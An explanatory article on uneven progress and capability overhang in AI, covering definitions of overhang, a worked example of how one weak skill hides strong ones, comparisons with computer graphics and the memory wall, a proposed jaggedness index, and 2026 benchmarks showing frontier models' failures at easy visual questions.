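# Uneven progress and capability overhang in AI: how to judge whether a visible breakthrough is a general advance

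## What do uneven progress and capability overhang mean?

Uneven progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the tendency of some abilities to improve much faster than others, within one system or across the field. A capability overhang is ability that AI systems already have but that tests, products or users have not yet drawn out. Both ideas matter because most people learn about AI from a few publicised results and infer from them what else a system can do.

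In November 2022, for example, Facebook researchers presented CICERO, a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game whose players bargain for alliances and often break them. According to Clark (2022), in *Import AI 310*, CICERO scored more than double the human players' average on an online version of the game. The researchers had taken a modest language model and trained it further on over 40,000 human games of Diplomacy, so the score did not show whether CICERO could negotiate a lease or add up a restaurant bill.

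The same habit produces the opposite mistake when someone sees a chatbot fail at a child's riddle and decides it can't be much use for programming either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, warns against both underestimating abilities that emerge quickly and overreacting to technical advances that may never turn into practical applications. It also describes the link between test scores and real-world performance as poorly understood, so even someone who could forecast the scores perfectly would be unsure of the consequences.

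### Models, tests and profiles

Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, write code or operate other software. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so older models lose the label as better ones appear.

Developers train these models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns from general text. Post-training then targets particular skills and behaviour, such as following instructions, solving mathematics problems or refusing dangerous requests. Post-training used to be the smaller job, but it has taken a growing share of the effort. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, dates the change to late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which write out long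 stretches of intermediate work before they answer. A developer can focus post-training on some skills and leave others alone.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each benchmark yields a number for one kind of work. A capability profile lists many such results, one for each kind of task. Companies publish parts of these profiles. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed that family of models at the company's "High" risk level in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and below it in AI self-improvement. This profile has three entries, each showing only whether the models reached a threshold, and it doesn't show how well they read a chart or plan a week's work.

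A related idea is jaggedness, which is how far a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the usual human pattern. (An experiment with management consultants popularized the phrase "jagged frontier".) For example, people who can prove theorems can nearly always count the chairs in a photograph, so a model that proves the theorems but miscounts the chairs is jagged. Uneven progress can make a model less jagged if the model improves fastest at the abilities where it trailed people most.

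### What writers mean by "overhang"

In discussions of AI, "overhang" first referred to computer hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), an entry by an AI forecasting research group, describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone writes the software. Once one such system exists, many more could soon follow, because owners would only need to reassign machines already in data centres. If the hardware is still expensive when the software arrives, powerful systems would stay rare for a while.

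Even this sense has no settled definition. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, an entry on a forum where much of this vocabulary developed, says an overhang occurs when new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than old ones did. Another post, *Taboo “compute overhang”*, reports that researchers use several definitions and that the writer's friends gave different answers. It recommends defining the term at each use or dropping it. Its best candidate for a definition is the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, acknowledges the debate and sides with AI Impacts, arguing that its definition matches the original use.

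In 2020 Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, widened the term "overhang" to cover know-how as well as machines. Jones described an overhang as a situation in which people have long been able to build transformative AI but nobody has realised it, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Are We in an AI Overhang?* Jones suspected that the world was in one, and that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, would prompt projects a hundred times larger.

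All of these writers were thinking about systems that nobody had yet built. For reading a publicised result, the sense that matters is about systems that already exist. The earliest documented use of that sense appears to be in the same newsletter issue that covered CICERO, dated 28 November 2022. Its writer, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was commenting on a list of 137 "emergent" abilities compiled by the researcher Jason Wei. These are things that small language models do badly and that larger ones, after an abrupt change, do much better. Researchers knew of these abilities only because somebody had built and run a test for each. Clark asked about the abilities that nobody had thought to test for, and concluded that "today's models are far more capable than we think".

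The phrase may be a little older, because Clark's remark that the overhang "just gets more and more significant" reads as if the overhang were already familiar. The idea is certainly older. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), which Clark co-wrote and which came out that February, had already noted that overall performance improves predictably as models grow, but that it is hard to predict which specific abilities will appear. Clark kept using the term. In a March 2023 remark posted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), Clark applied it to GPT-4 and said that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full range of the model's abilities at release. The title of Clark (2025), in *Import AI 438*, includes the phrase "cyber capability overhang".

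Wei's list shows that testing turns up abilities, but not how many remain to be found, so it supports less than Clark concluded from it. An ability that went unnoticed for a long time is better evidence. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) tested a version of GPT-3 on arithmetic word problems, with and without the sentence "Let's think step by step" before each answer. Adding the sentence raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on one benchmark, MultiArith, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder one, GSM8K. The model was not retrained between the two conditions, so the extra correct answers came from ability that the plain question had failed to draw out.

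Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the first paper on this kind of prompting appeared 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, and takes the episode as a sign that nobody can reliably establish what a model can do before its release. However, the figures above come from a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, so some of the ability may have come from that training rather than being there for the full 19 months.

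### OpenAI's version: what people leave unused

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) uses the phrase differently, defining the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and what a typical person does with them. In this sense, the abilities are already known and heavy users rely on them daily, but most other people don't.

To measure the gap, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model generates while it works towards an answer. Among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan, the user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. The average OpenAI employee used fifteen times as many. Across more than 70 countries, the leading ones used three times as much per person as the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, so the pattern did not simply follow wealth. Among monthly active users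 of OpenAI's paid Enterprise product, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% reasoning and 12% search.

These figures only loosely fit the definition, which compares use with ability. The sevenfold figure compares one group's use with another's, an imperfect proxy, according to a footnote in the report, because it does not capture the true ceiling of the tools. Power users used almost three times as much reasoning per message as typical users, so much of the rest of the sevenfold gap must come from sending more messages. And a person who wants a recipe doesn't need a long chain of reasoning, however capable the model. The country comparison has a further weakness, according to OpenAI's methodology note, because where $20 is a larger share of income, the people who pay it are probably keener users than their neighbours. The Enterprise figures are the most telling because they count people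 who had access to a tool but had never used it.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in the remedy. The German technology site heise online objected in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* that heavier use would benefit OpenAI first, and that the company equates the use of reasoning with productivity. OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used advanced features reported saving more time, but those workers may have had jobs with more time to save. OpenAI's definition of the overhang also varies. Three days before OpenAI announced the report, its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defined the overhang by the value that people and businesses capture from AI, which depends on much besides how they use it.

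From here on, "capability overhang" means ability that existing systems have but that tests, products or users have not yet drawn out. It excludes spare chips and unbuilt systems. It includes both Clark's undiscovered abilities, which testers are missing, and OpenAI's untouched data-analysis tool, which users are missing. An overhang is therefore always relative to somebody's efforts to draw the ability out. Goemans and colleagues, who use the term mainly for what evaluators fail to draw out, similarly describe developers moving from asking what a model can do to asking what a person with given resources could get out of it in a given time.

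### How one weak ability hides strong ones

Uneven progress is one cause of capability overhang. Many useful tasks need several abilities in sequence, and a strong ability is of no use in such a task while a weak one later in the sequence keeps failing.

Take an invented office job. An AI assistant has to find the right invoices, work out what each customer owes, and enter the totals in an accounting program by clicking through its screens. It manages the first step 95% of the time, the second 95% and the third 20%. Suppose that every step must succeed, that nobody retries or repairs a failure, and that success at one step makes success at the next neither likelier nor less likely. The chance of finishing the job is then the product of the three:

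0.95 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.18, or 18%.

Now the developer releases a version that gets the clicking right 90% of the time and is otherwise identical:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.81, or 81%.

| Change to the assistant | Find invoices | Work out totals | Enter totals | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 20% | 18% |
| Perfect the two strong steps | 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Raise the weak step halfway | 95% | 95% | 50% | 45% |
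| Raise the weak step to 90% | 95% | 95% | 90% | 81% |

Someone who had seen only a demonstration of the invoice arithmetic would have expected the old version to finish the job nearly every time, while someone who had tried only the whole job would have concluded it was hopeless with accounts. The new version's jump from 18% to 81% looks like a broad advance in intelligence, but only one of the three skills improved.

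The overhang in this example lies in the first two steps. A clerk who did the clicking without error could have finished about 90% of the jobs with the old version, but an office that looked only at the 18% would never have tried this. The old version had no hidden ability to do the whole job at 81%, because it could not click.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the possibility that stored-up ability of this kind could come out suddenly. A machine that reached human-level understanding and could read very fast would quickly absorb the internet. Participants in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group on the book, were doubtful. One objected that such a machine would surely have read most of the internet already, while learning to read. Another suggested that reading might fail entirely until some insight makes it work, but conceded that the jump in reading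 ability would then need explaining.

The arithmetic supports the doubters. With the first two steps fixed, the chance of finishing is always 0.9025 times the chance of clicking correctly. If clicking improves a little with each of ten releases, the chance of finishing does too. A sudden change requires either a jump in the weak ability itself or people who are waiting for a threshold. An office, for example, might refuse to hand over its accounts if the success rate is below 80%.

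Reasoning models look like a case of one weak ability limiting others. Goemans and colleagues recount that giving earlier models more computation when answering had done little to improve them, which is part of why reasoning models did not appear sooner. Then developers applied reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and models became able to use the extra computation. The training may have made knowledge already in the models usable by enabling them to sustain a long line of work, or it may have taught them something new.

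The distinction matters for how much overhang remains. In the discussion under *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a 2025 post, one commenter doubted that better prompts and surrounding software would get much more out of current models. The commenter's evidence was that METR, which tests frontier models, had gained little from such work compared with waiting six months for developers to improve their post-training. The commenter also thought the rise of reasoning models showed that earlier models had abilities better post-training could bring out, but found it unclear how much of that remained. When a small amount of training brings out a large ability, it suggests that most of the ability was already there, but this inference weakens as the amount of training needed increases.

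## What does the comparison with computer graphics teach?

Computer graphics is an older case of uneven progress, with a record long enough to check. In the 1980s, computer-generated people looked like cartoons, but modern games can draw faces and weather that pass for film. Much of the rest of computing improved far more slowly, so anyone who judged computers by their graphics would have overestimated what else they could do. People who judge AI by its most striking results can make the same mistake.

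Lanier (2001), a computer scientist who worked on virtual reality, made a related complaint about computing as a whole in *The Central Metaphor of Everything?*. He thought people were wrongly extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, from hardware to software. Machines had become a million times better in half a century, while software had not kept pace and had arguably got worse. He suspected that the real divide was between systems with simple connections to their surroundings and systems with complicated ones. Drawing a picture seems to be near the simple end, since the program takes a description of a scene and returns coloured dots.

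### What lagged behind

Memory is the best-documented case of a component falling behind. A processor can't work on data until they arrive from the memory chips, so a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time idle. In *Hitting the Memory Wall*, Wulf and McKee (1994) asked how long processors would have to wait for data if their speed kept growing by 80% a year and memory speed by only 7%.

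To cut the waiting, a processor keeps some data in a cache, a small, fast store close by. If p is the share of requests that the cache can answer, t_c the time the cache takes and t_m the time main memory takes, the average time per request is:

t_avg = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m

Suppose the cache answers 99% of requests in one cycle (one tick of the processor's clock) and main memory takes four cycles. The average is 0.99 + 0.04 = 1.03 cycles, so the slow memory hardly matters. But the gap widens every year by a factor of 1.80 ÷ 1.07, or about 1.68. After ten years main memory takes about 725 cycles, and the 1% of requests that go there raise the average to 8.25. Wulf and McKee estimated that at least one instruction in five uses memory, so once the average passes five cycles, a faster processor no longer finishes the job sooner. They called this the memory wall and predicted it was less than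 a decade away.

Wulf and McKee also wrote that they were probably wrong, because every earlier forecast of this kind had relied on an unstated assumption that later proved false. HPCwire's *Up Against the Memory Wall* (2008) attributes the escape from the memory wall to caches, which grew from kilobytes to megabytes and became more sophisticated. *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, a critique of the paper, disputes the assumption that the cache's failure rate stays fixed. This seems the better explanation, because Wulf and McKee had already assumed a perfect cache, which failed only on data that had not been requested before.

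Engineers worked around memory delays but barely shortened them. Chang (2017), in *Understanding and Improving the Latency of DRAM-Based Memory Systems*, found that the delay before a memory chip delivers its data had stayed almost constant for two decades while the chip's capacity grew sharply. *Rethinking the Producer-Consumer Relationship in Modern DRAM-Based Systems* (2024) found no significant improvement in any of four such delays over a similar span.

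Compilers improved slowly too. A compiler translates code into instructions for the processor, and a better one can make the same program run faster on the same machine. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed, half in jest, that compiler advances double the speed of programs every 18 years. Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, ran the test Proebsting had suggested, comparing programs with the compiler's speed improvements switched on and off. Ordinary programs ran 3.3 times faster with them on, and scientific ones 8.1 times. Over 45 years of compiler research, the gain for ordinary programs works out to about 2.8% a year, compared with the 60% a year that Scott expected from hardware.

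Scott's test probably understates the progress a little, because even with the improvements switched off, the compiler used some techniques that the earliest compilers lacked. But a blog post with the same title, *On Proebsting's Law* (2021), found even less progress. Code compiled with the 2020 version of the LLVM compiler ran only 10–20% faster than code compiled with the 2010 version. The comparison was informal, and the test code was so carefully tuned by hand that a compiler had little left to improve. Proebsting suggested that researchers should perhaps work on making programmers more productive, and a speed test would not measure such gains.

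Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, supply the figures for the fast end of the comparison.

| What improved | Gain over about 20 years | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed of server hardware used for AI | 60,000 times | Gholami and colleagues |
| Memory capacity | 128 times | Chang |
| Data that memory delivers per second | 20 to 100 times | Chang; Gholami and colleagues |
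| Data that links between chips carry per second | 30 times | Gholami and colleagues |
| Program speed, from better compilers alone | 1.7 times | Calculated from Scott's 2.8% a year |
| Delay before memory responds | 1.3 times | Chang |

The periods don't match exactly, and the top row is a theoretical peak that a chip reaches only if data arrive fast enough. Even so, the spread is enormous, and progress was also uneven within the graphics chips themselves. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that the chips' speed at 16-bit arithmetic, which is fast, low-precision and suited to AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory took about 3.3 years to double. Over a decade, those rates multiply arithmetic speed by about 130, and memory size and speed by about eight.

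Game characters are the most familiar comparison, since they appear on the same screen as the graphics. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Electric Dreams, Part 1*, the researchers John Laird and Michael van Lent declared in 2001 that the graphics race "seems to have run its course" and that games were coming to be compared by how good their AI was. Five years later, about six months before the PlayStation 3 went on sale, Laird was still saying that graphics were topping out. The characters changed much less than the graphics did. According to *Using Behavior Objects to Manage Complexity in Virtual Worlds* (2015), scripts were still the state of the art for what characters in large open-world games did outside combat. *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) described most game AI as finding routes and acting out behaviour that human designers had planned.

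Studios kept game characters scripted partly by choice. The game AI researcher Alexander Nareyek explained in the computing magazine ACM Queue in the early 2000s that studios often did not want very independent characters, because unpredictable behaviour is hard to test and may be no fun to play against. Scripted characters are therefore weaker evidence of a hard technical problem than memory delay, which engineers had good reason to reduce.

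### Why graphics ran ahead

Drawing splits easily into parts because a screen shows thousands to millions of dots at once, and a chip can usually compute one without waiting for another. *Recent progress and challenges in exploiting graphics processors in computational fluid dynamics* (2013) explains that this work depends on how much the chip finishes per second rather than how quickly it finishes any one piece. Designers could therefore keep adding simple processing units that worked side by side. Slow memory also did less harm, since a chip waiting for the data for one dot could work on another. A program can't fill the wait this way if every step needs the result of the previous one.

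Graphics also had customers. The same 2013 paper attributes the chips' growth mainly to the video game industry's demand for fast, high-quality pictures, and *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) notes that this large, competitive market drove down prices.

And customers could see what they were paying for. Nareyek observed that "a beautiful sunset is much easier to sell" than an opponent's clever reasoning, and that studios often left character behaviour until late in development. Players were poor judges of intelligence anyway. Rock Paper Shotgun reports that when the makers of the shooting game Halo simply doubled an enemy's health, testers said the enemy seemed smarter. (Some AI abilities have similar advantages over others, such as results that are cheap to check.)

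The success of graphics may even have held back character behaviour. Nareyek thought that faster graphics cards were freeing the main processor to work on behaviour, and surveys at the time showed that the share of processor time spent on behaviour was growing. But about a decade later, *Using Behavior Objects to Manage Complexity in Virtual Worlds* found that graphics and physics still took almost all of the main processor's time in big-budget games. Each character had several milliseconds per second to decide what to do, which was too little for methods that plan ahead.

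### What one fast part does for the whole

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. If a share f of the running time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Suppose a studio's computer takes 100 minutes to prepare a scene, spending 40 on drawing and 60 on everything else. A new chip draws 100 times faster, which cuts the drawing time to 24 seconds. The whole job now takes 60.4 minutes, so it runs 100 ÷ 60.4 = 1.66 times faster. An infinitely fast chip would raise that only to 1.67.

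If drawing had taken 90 of the 100 minutes, the same chip would have made the whole job about nine times faster, and if drawing had taken 99 minutes, about fifty times faster. Someone who watches a demonstration of the chip sees the hundredfold gain but can't tell which case applies. The same arithmetic applies to the memory wall, where the processor speeds up and memory doesn't.

In the earlier invoice example, success rates multiplied, so a step that always failed would have made the whole job fail. Here times add, so a slow part only delays the job. The law also assumes that the job stays the same. Game studios used much of their extra speed to draw richer pictures instead of finishing sooner, so drawing took longer than the formula would predict.

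### What the film shows hid

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, draws a different lesson from graphics. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from August 2025, Newman recalls going to SIGGRAPH, the annual computer graphics conference, in the 1980s and 1990s. Its highlight was a two-hour film show that mixed academic work with clips from unreleased Hollywood films. Each year's films added something important, such as shadows, diffuse lighting or the play of light on texture. Newman would marvel at how real an adventurer looked in flickering torchlight, then see a new method for making hair flow a year later and laugh at how cartoonish the adventurer's hair had been.

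Whatever the pictures suggested about memory or compilers, this viewer misjudged the pictures themselves. The hair was bad all along, but it didn't look bad until better hair appeared. Newman thinks the same thing happens with AI, with each new model so impressive that people can't see what it lacks until the next one arrives. One of Newman's examples is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said at the launch of GPT-5 that continuous learning was what still separated AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability in every area. Newman had never heard Altman mention that gap before.

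*The AI Progress Paradox*, an earlier essay by Newman, offers the explanation that people see the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them. Until a self-driving car can stay in its lane, its makers can't send it out where it will meet windblown rubbish, and until it can handle rubbish, it won't drive enough miles to meet many fire engines. Newman knew of nobody who had predicted that people would confuse the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

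If Newman is right, any list of what a current model lacks is probably too short. Even so, the goal need not keep receding, since the SIGGRAPH films did gain shadows and then convincing hair. In the earlier essay, Newman observed that AI had succeeded only on tasks that a qualified person might finish in a few minutes, and warned against assuming that large, open-ended work would soon follow. By August 2025, Newman was reporting that models could complete software tasks of around two hours. A newly noticed gap is a reason to revise an old estimate of how much work remains, but it is little help in predicting how long the gap will last.

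### Where the comparison breaks down

The advance that gave us better pictures spread beyond graphics, although the graphics analogy treats it as confined there. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (2024) traces how graphics chips began as specialised devices for drawing images quickly. In 2001 Nvidia's GeForce3 let developers program the chip directly, and by the middle of the decade scientists and engineers widely recognised that such chips could speed up their calculations. Graphics chips are very good at multiplying large grids of numbers, so they also suited deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which relies on that operation. Developers use deep learning to build today's language models.

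Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that the lack of such a chip had held back deep learning. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary methods decades earlier, but ordinary processors handled the multiplication badly. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Hooker calls the use of graphics chips for deep learning a fluke, because their designers made them for games and films.

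So someone in 2000 who took game graphics as a sign that computers would soon do other remarkable things would have been right. The arithmetic used to produce the graphics was also useful for other tasks, though the pictures themselves couldn't show this. To judge how far an advance might spread, it therefore helps to ask which operation improved and what else depends on it.

Even this advance did not help everything equally. Hooker reports that capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's top chips at 64-bit arithmetic, a high-precision kind used in scientific computing, peaked in 2022 and then fell, as the company favoured the lower precision that AI uses. Memory has also become a bottleneck again. Gholami and colleagues found that GPT-2 took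 much longer to run than BERT, though the two language models needed about the same amount of arithmetic. GPT-2 generates text one piece at a time, so it had to fetch far more data from memory than BERT, which processes a whole passage together.

The analogy is also weak because a language model can do many jobs, while a renderer, the program that draws a scene, does only one. A single round of training may therefore improve several of a language model's abilities together, such as writing letters, translating and fixing computer programs. How often that happens is an empirical question.

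Game characters have started to benefit from language models. *What Can I Do for You* (2026) tested a companion character in a virtual-reality puzzle game. The system converts the player's speech and the state of the game into text, passes it to a language model, and turns the output into speech and actions within the game. The companion could reduce players' workload, but help that came without any interaction could weaken their sense of taking part. The experiment shows that a skill game developers had mostly scripted by hand can now come from a model developed outside their field and not built specially for games. One experimental game doesn't show that commercial studios have solved the problem of believable characters.

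## How uneven are today's leading AI models?

To measure how uneven a model is, researchers need a common scale for its abilities, since a score of 60% might be poor on one test and extraordinary on another. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposed using the spread of human scores as that scale. It also defined the jaggedness index, a single number for how far a model's results scatter along the scale.

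### One number for jaggedness

The calculation takes one task at a time. Start with the model's score x, subtract the average human score μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The result is a z-score. A z-score of 2 puts the model two standard deviations above the average person, and −1 puts it one below. Some z-scores would be enormous, because models far outdo people at certain tasks, so Morris and colleagues clip them at a limit C, for instance 3:

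z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) ÷ σ))

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks, where z̄′ is their average:

J = √(Σ(z′ − z̄′)² ÷ N)

J lies between 0 and C. A model scores 0, meaning its performance is perfectly smooth, if it is better than people by the same margin on every task, or worse by the same margin on every task, however large.

Morris and colleagues worked through an example with two of Google's models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics competition for strong school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles where the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples.

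| | Mathematics | z-score | Visual puzzles | z-score | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (22.8) | 0 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the difference between the two z-scores. For Gemini 3 Pro, J is (2.29 − 0.47) ÷ 2 = 0.91. The newer model did better on both tests but improved far more on the puzzles, where its predecessor had scored below people, so it is less jagged.

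Morris and colleagues offered these figures only to illustrate the method, and left measuring real models to later work. Two tasks are too few, but it isn't obvious which ones to add. The choice can change a model's index even if the model stays the same. If Gemini 2.5 Pro took eight more mathematics tests and did equally well on each, its index would fall from 1.50 to 0.90, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's.

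Morris and colleagues consider several sources for a list of tasks and see drawbacks in each. Psychologists' lists of mental abilities are conveniently short but may omit abilities that people don't have. Practical skills are more relevant to someone choosing a product, but one European catalogue of them has about 14,000 entries. Records of what people use AI for reflect its effects on the world, but they lag behind the technology and change with the economy.

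Clipping can hide growing unevenness as models improve. Suppose a model's true z-scores on two tasks are 4 and 2. With a limit of 3, they become 3 and 2, and J is 0.5. If its successor's true z-scores are 8 and 3.5, both become 3 and J falls to 0, even though the gap between the two abilities has more than doubled. A test's maximum score can also distort J. Full marks give a z-score of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model with perfect scores on both would have a J of 0.47 only because the tests have different maximum z-scores.

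Very easy tasks also distort the index. If people average 99% on a task, with a standard deviation of one point, a model that scores 96% is three standard deviations below them. Clipping then gives it the same value as a model that scores 20%. This matters because failures at easy tasks are what make people call a model jagged.

J also depends on which people the model is compared with. In mathematics, the worked example uses competition entrants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were compared with ordinary adults instead, it would probably reach the upper limit in mathematics, and its J would rise to about 2.

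### A profile of ten abilities

A full profile of a model's abilities gives detail that a single score leaves out. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its profile on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of test results. The profile has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A model earns the full 10% in a domain by matching a well-educated adult and gets no credit for doing better, so the profile shows where a model falls short of that standard but not how far it exceeds it.

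GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these scores are out of date, but the 30-point gain is a good example of uneven progress. Seven points came from reasoning, six each from mathematics and hearing, and none from speed or either kind of long-term memory. Both models scored zero on storing new memories.

Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities separately because a model can often use a strength to make up for a weakness in a broader task. For example, a model that retains nothing between conversations can still appear to remember a client if software gives it their old correspondence each morning, because it reads very fast. The client won't notice the missing memory until the correspondence grows too long for the model to take in at once. Until then, the client will overestimate the system, whereas someone watching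 the invoice assistant described earlier would underestimate it because its poor clicking hid its good arithmetic.

The total can mislead in the same way. A model with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would score 90%, which sounds close to a capable adult, but it couldn't learn a job over several months. Equal weights are a reasonable default for measuring breadth, but few jobs need all ten abilities equally.

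### Easy questions, asked again and again

The peaks are now much higher than GPT-5's. OpenAI's launch announcement for *GPT-6 Astra*, a model released in September 2026, lists 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzle test above. But according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model reached 99.9% with OpenAI's own supporting software and 62.7% with the standard software that treats every company's models alike.

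Leading models are also uneven across their strongest abilities. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into an index with separate versions for particular fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

The best recent evidence of the low points comes from a test of 544 questions that almost anyone can answer, which Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues wrote for Google (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four, with an original and three close variants.

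Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% under a stricter standard that counts a family only if the model gets every variant right on all four tries. The best model reached 92.4% by that standard. Faisal (2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

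Some of the drop is arithmetic, because a model completes a family only if all sixteen answers are correct. If a model got 3% of its answers wrong and the errors fell at random, it would complete a family only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time. The leading models did far better, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

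With more tries, the models could usually do the tasks they had failed. Given four tries at each question, the top five got every family right. The least consistent of the twelve models that Kelly and colleagues compared in detail completed 18.6% of families without an error, but with repeated tries all twelve could solve at least 98.5%. An ability that shows up only on some tries is not much use to someone who asks once and acts on the answer. In that respect it is a kind of capability overhang, which a developer might remove by making the model more consistent without teaching it anything new.

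The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions limits what can be concluded from the scores. They tried each original question four times on each of five models from earlier in 2026, and kept it only if at least one of those twenty attempts failed. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. Questions that all five models always got right were left out, so 96% is probably lower than these models would score on easy questions in general. Comparing the newest models with those five is also not a fair measure of progress, because the five models' mistakes helped determine which questions were included.

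### What models miss in pictures

Two other benchmarks from late 2026 consist entirely of visual questions, and models score much lower on them. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 short-answer questions. Su and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, kept a question only if three people had independently answered it correctly, and threw out any that a model could answer without the picture. Models had three tries at each question and needed just one correct answer, but the best model, GPT-6 Astra, still solved only 65.6%.

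That average covers a wide range. Astra correctly answered 92.6% of the questions about grids and 84.0% of those about following a line, but only 27.5% of those about counting. No other model did better on counting. One picture contained 106 rings of a certain colour, and Astra's three answers were 56, 78 and 121. Another picture had a speech bubble containing the nonsense word "cirto". Astra and three other models read it as "grito", Spanish for a shout, which is the word one might expect there.

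The ring-counting question also raises some doubt about how easy the questions are. Few people could count 106 rings at a glance, although a patient person can do it, and Su and colleagues let their annotators zoom in.

A bigger problem is that Su and colleagues removed questions that models had already mastered. Suppose a model correctly answers 950 of 1,000 everyday questions about pictures. It would score only 50% on a benchmark made from its 50 failures and 50 of its successes. Su and colleagues warn that their scores do not estimate how often models fail in daily life. Kelly and colleagues used a much gentler filter and included many questions without pictures. These two choices probably explain most of the difference between 65.6% and 96%.

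Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) chose the questions for *Humanity's Sixth Sense* by human review instead. The data company Scale AI and the AI company Elorian built this benchmark to test what people infer from a scene, such as whether a car will fit into a gap or why someone has stopped running for a bus. Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, and three rounds of reviewers rejected any that were ambiguous, needed expert knowledge or only required sharp eyesight. Of the 522 tasks that remained, a little over half use still images and the rest use video.

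Twenty people who took the test got 93.1% right. The best of 25 models was again GPT-6 Astra, at 53.6%. When Guo and colleagues removed the pictures and videos, Astra's score fell to 6.6%, so it was not simply guessing from the wording of the questions.

Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), on the company's website, includes examples of leading models misinterpreting images. One photograph shows a shelf of law journals with gaps between the books. Asked whether two more would fit, three leading models, including Astra, answered no on all three tries, though they would. In a picture of a small plane in a hangar, open access panels show that the people around it are crew, but all three models identified them as visitors. Some wrong answers were closer to correct. When asked where a traveller in a painting had entered the frame, the models answered the lower-left side,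 but the correct answer was the bottom edge.

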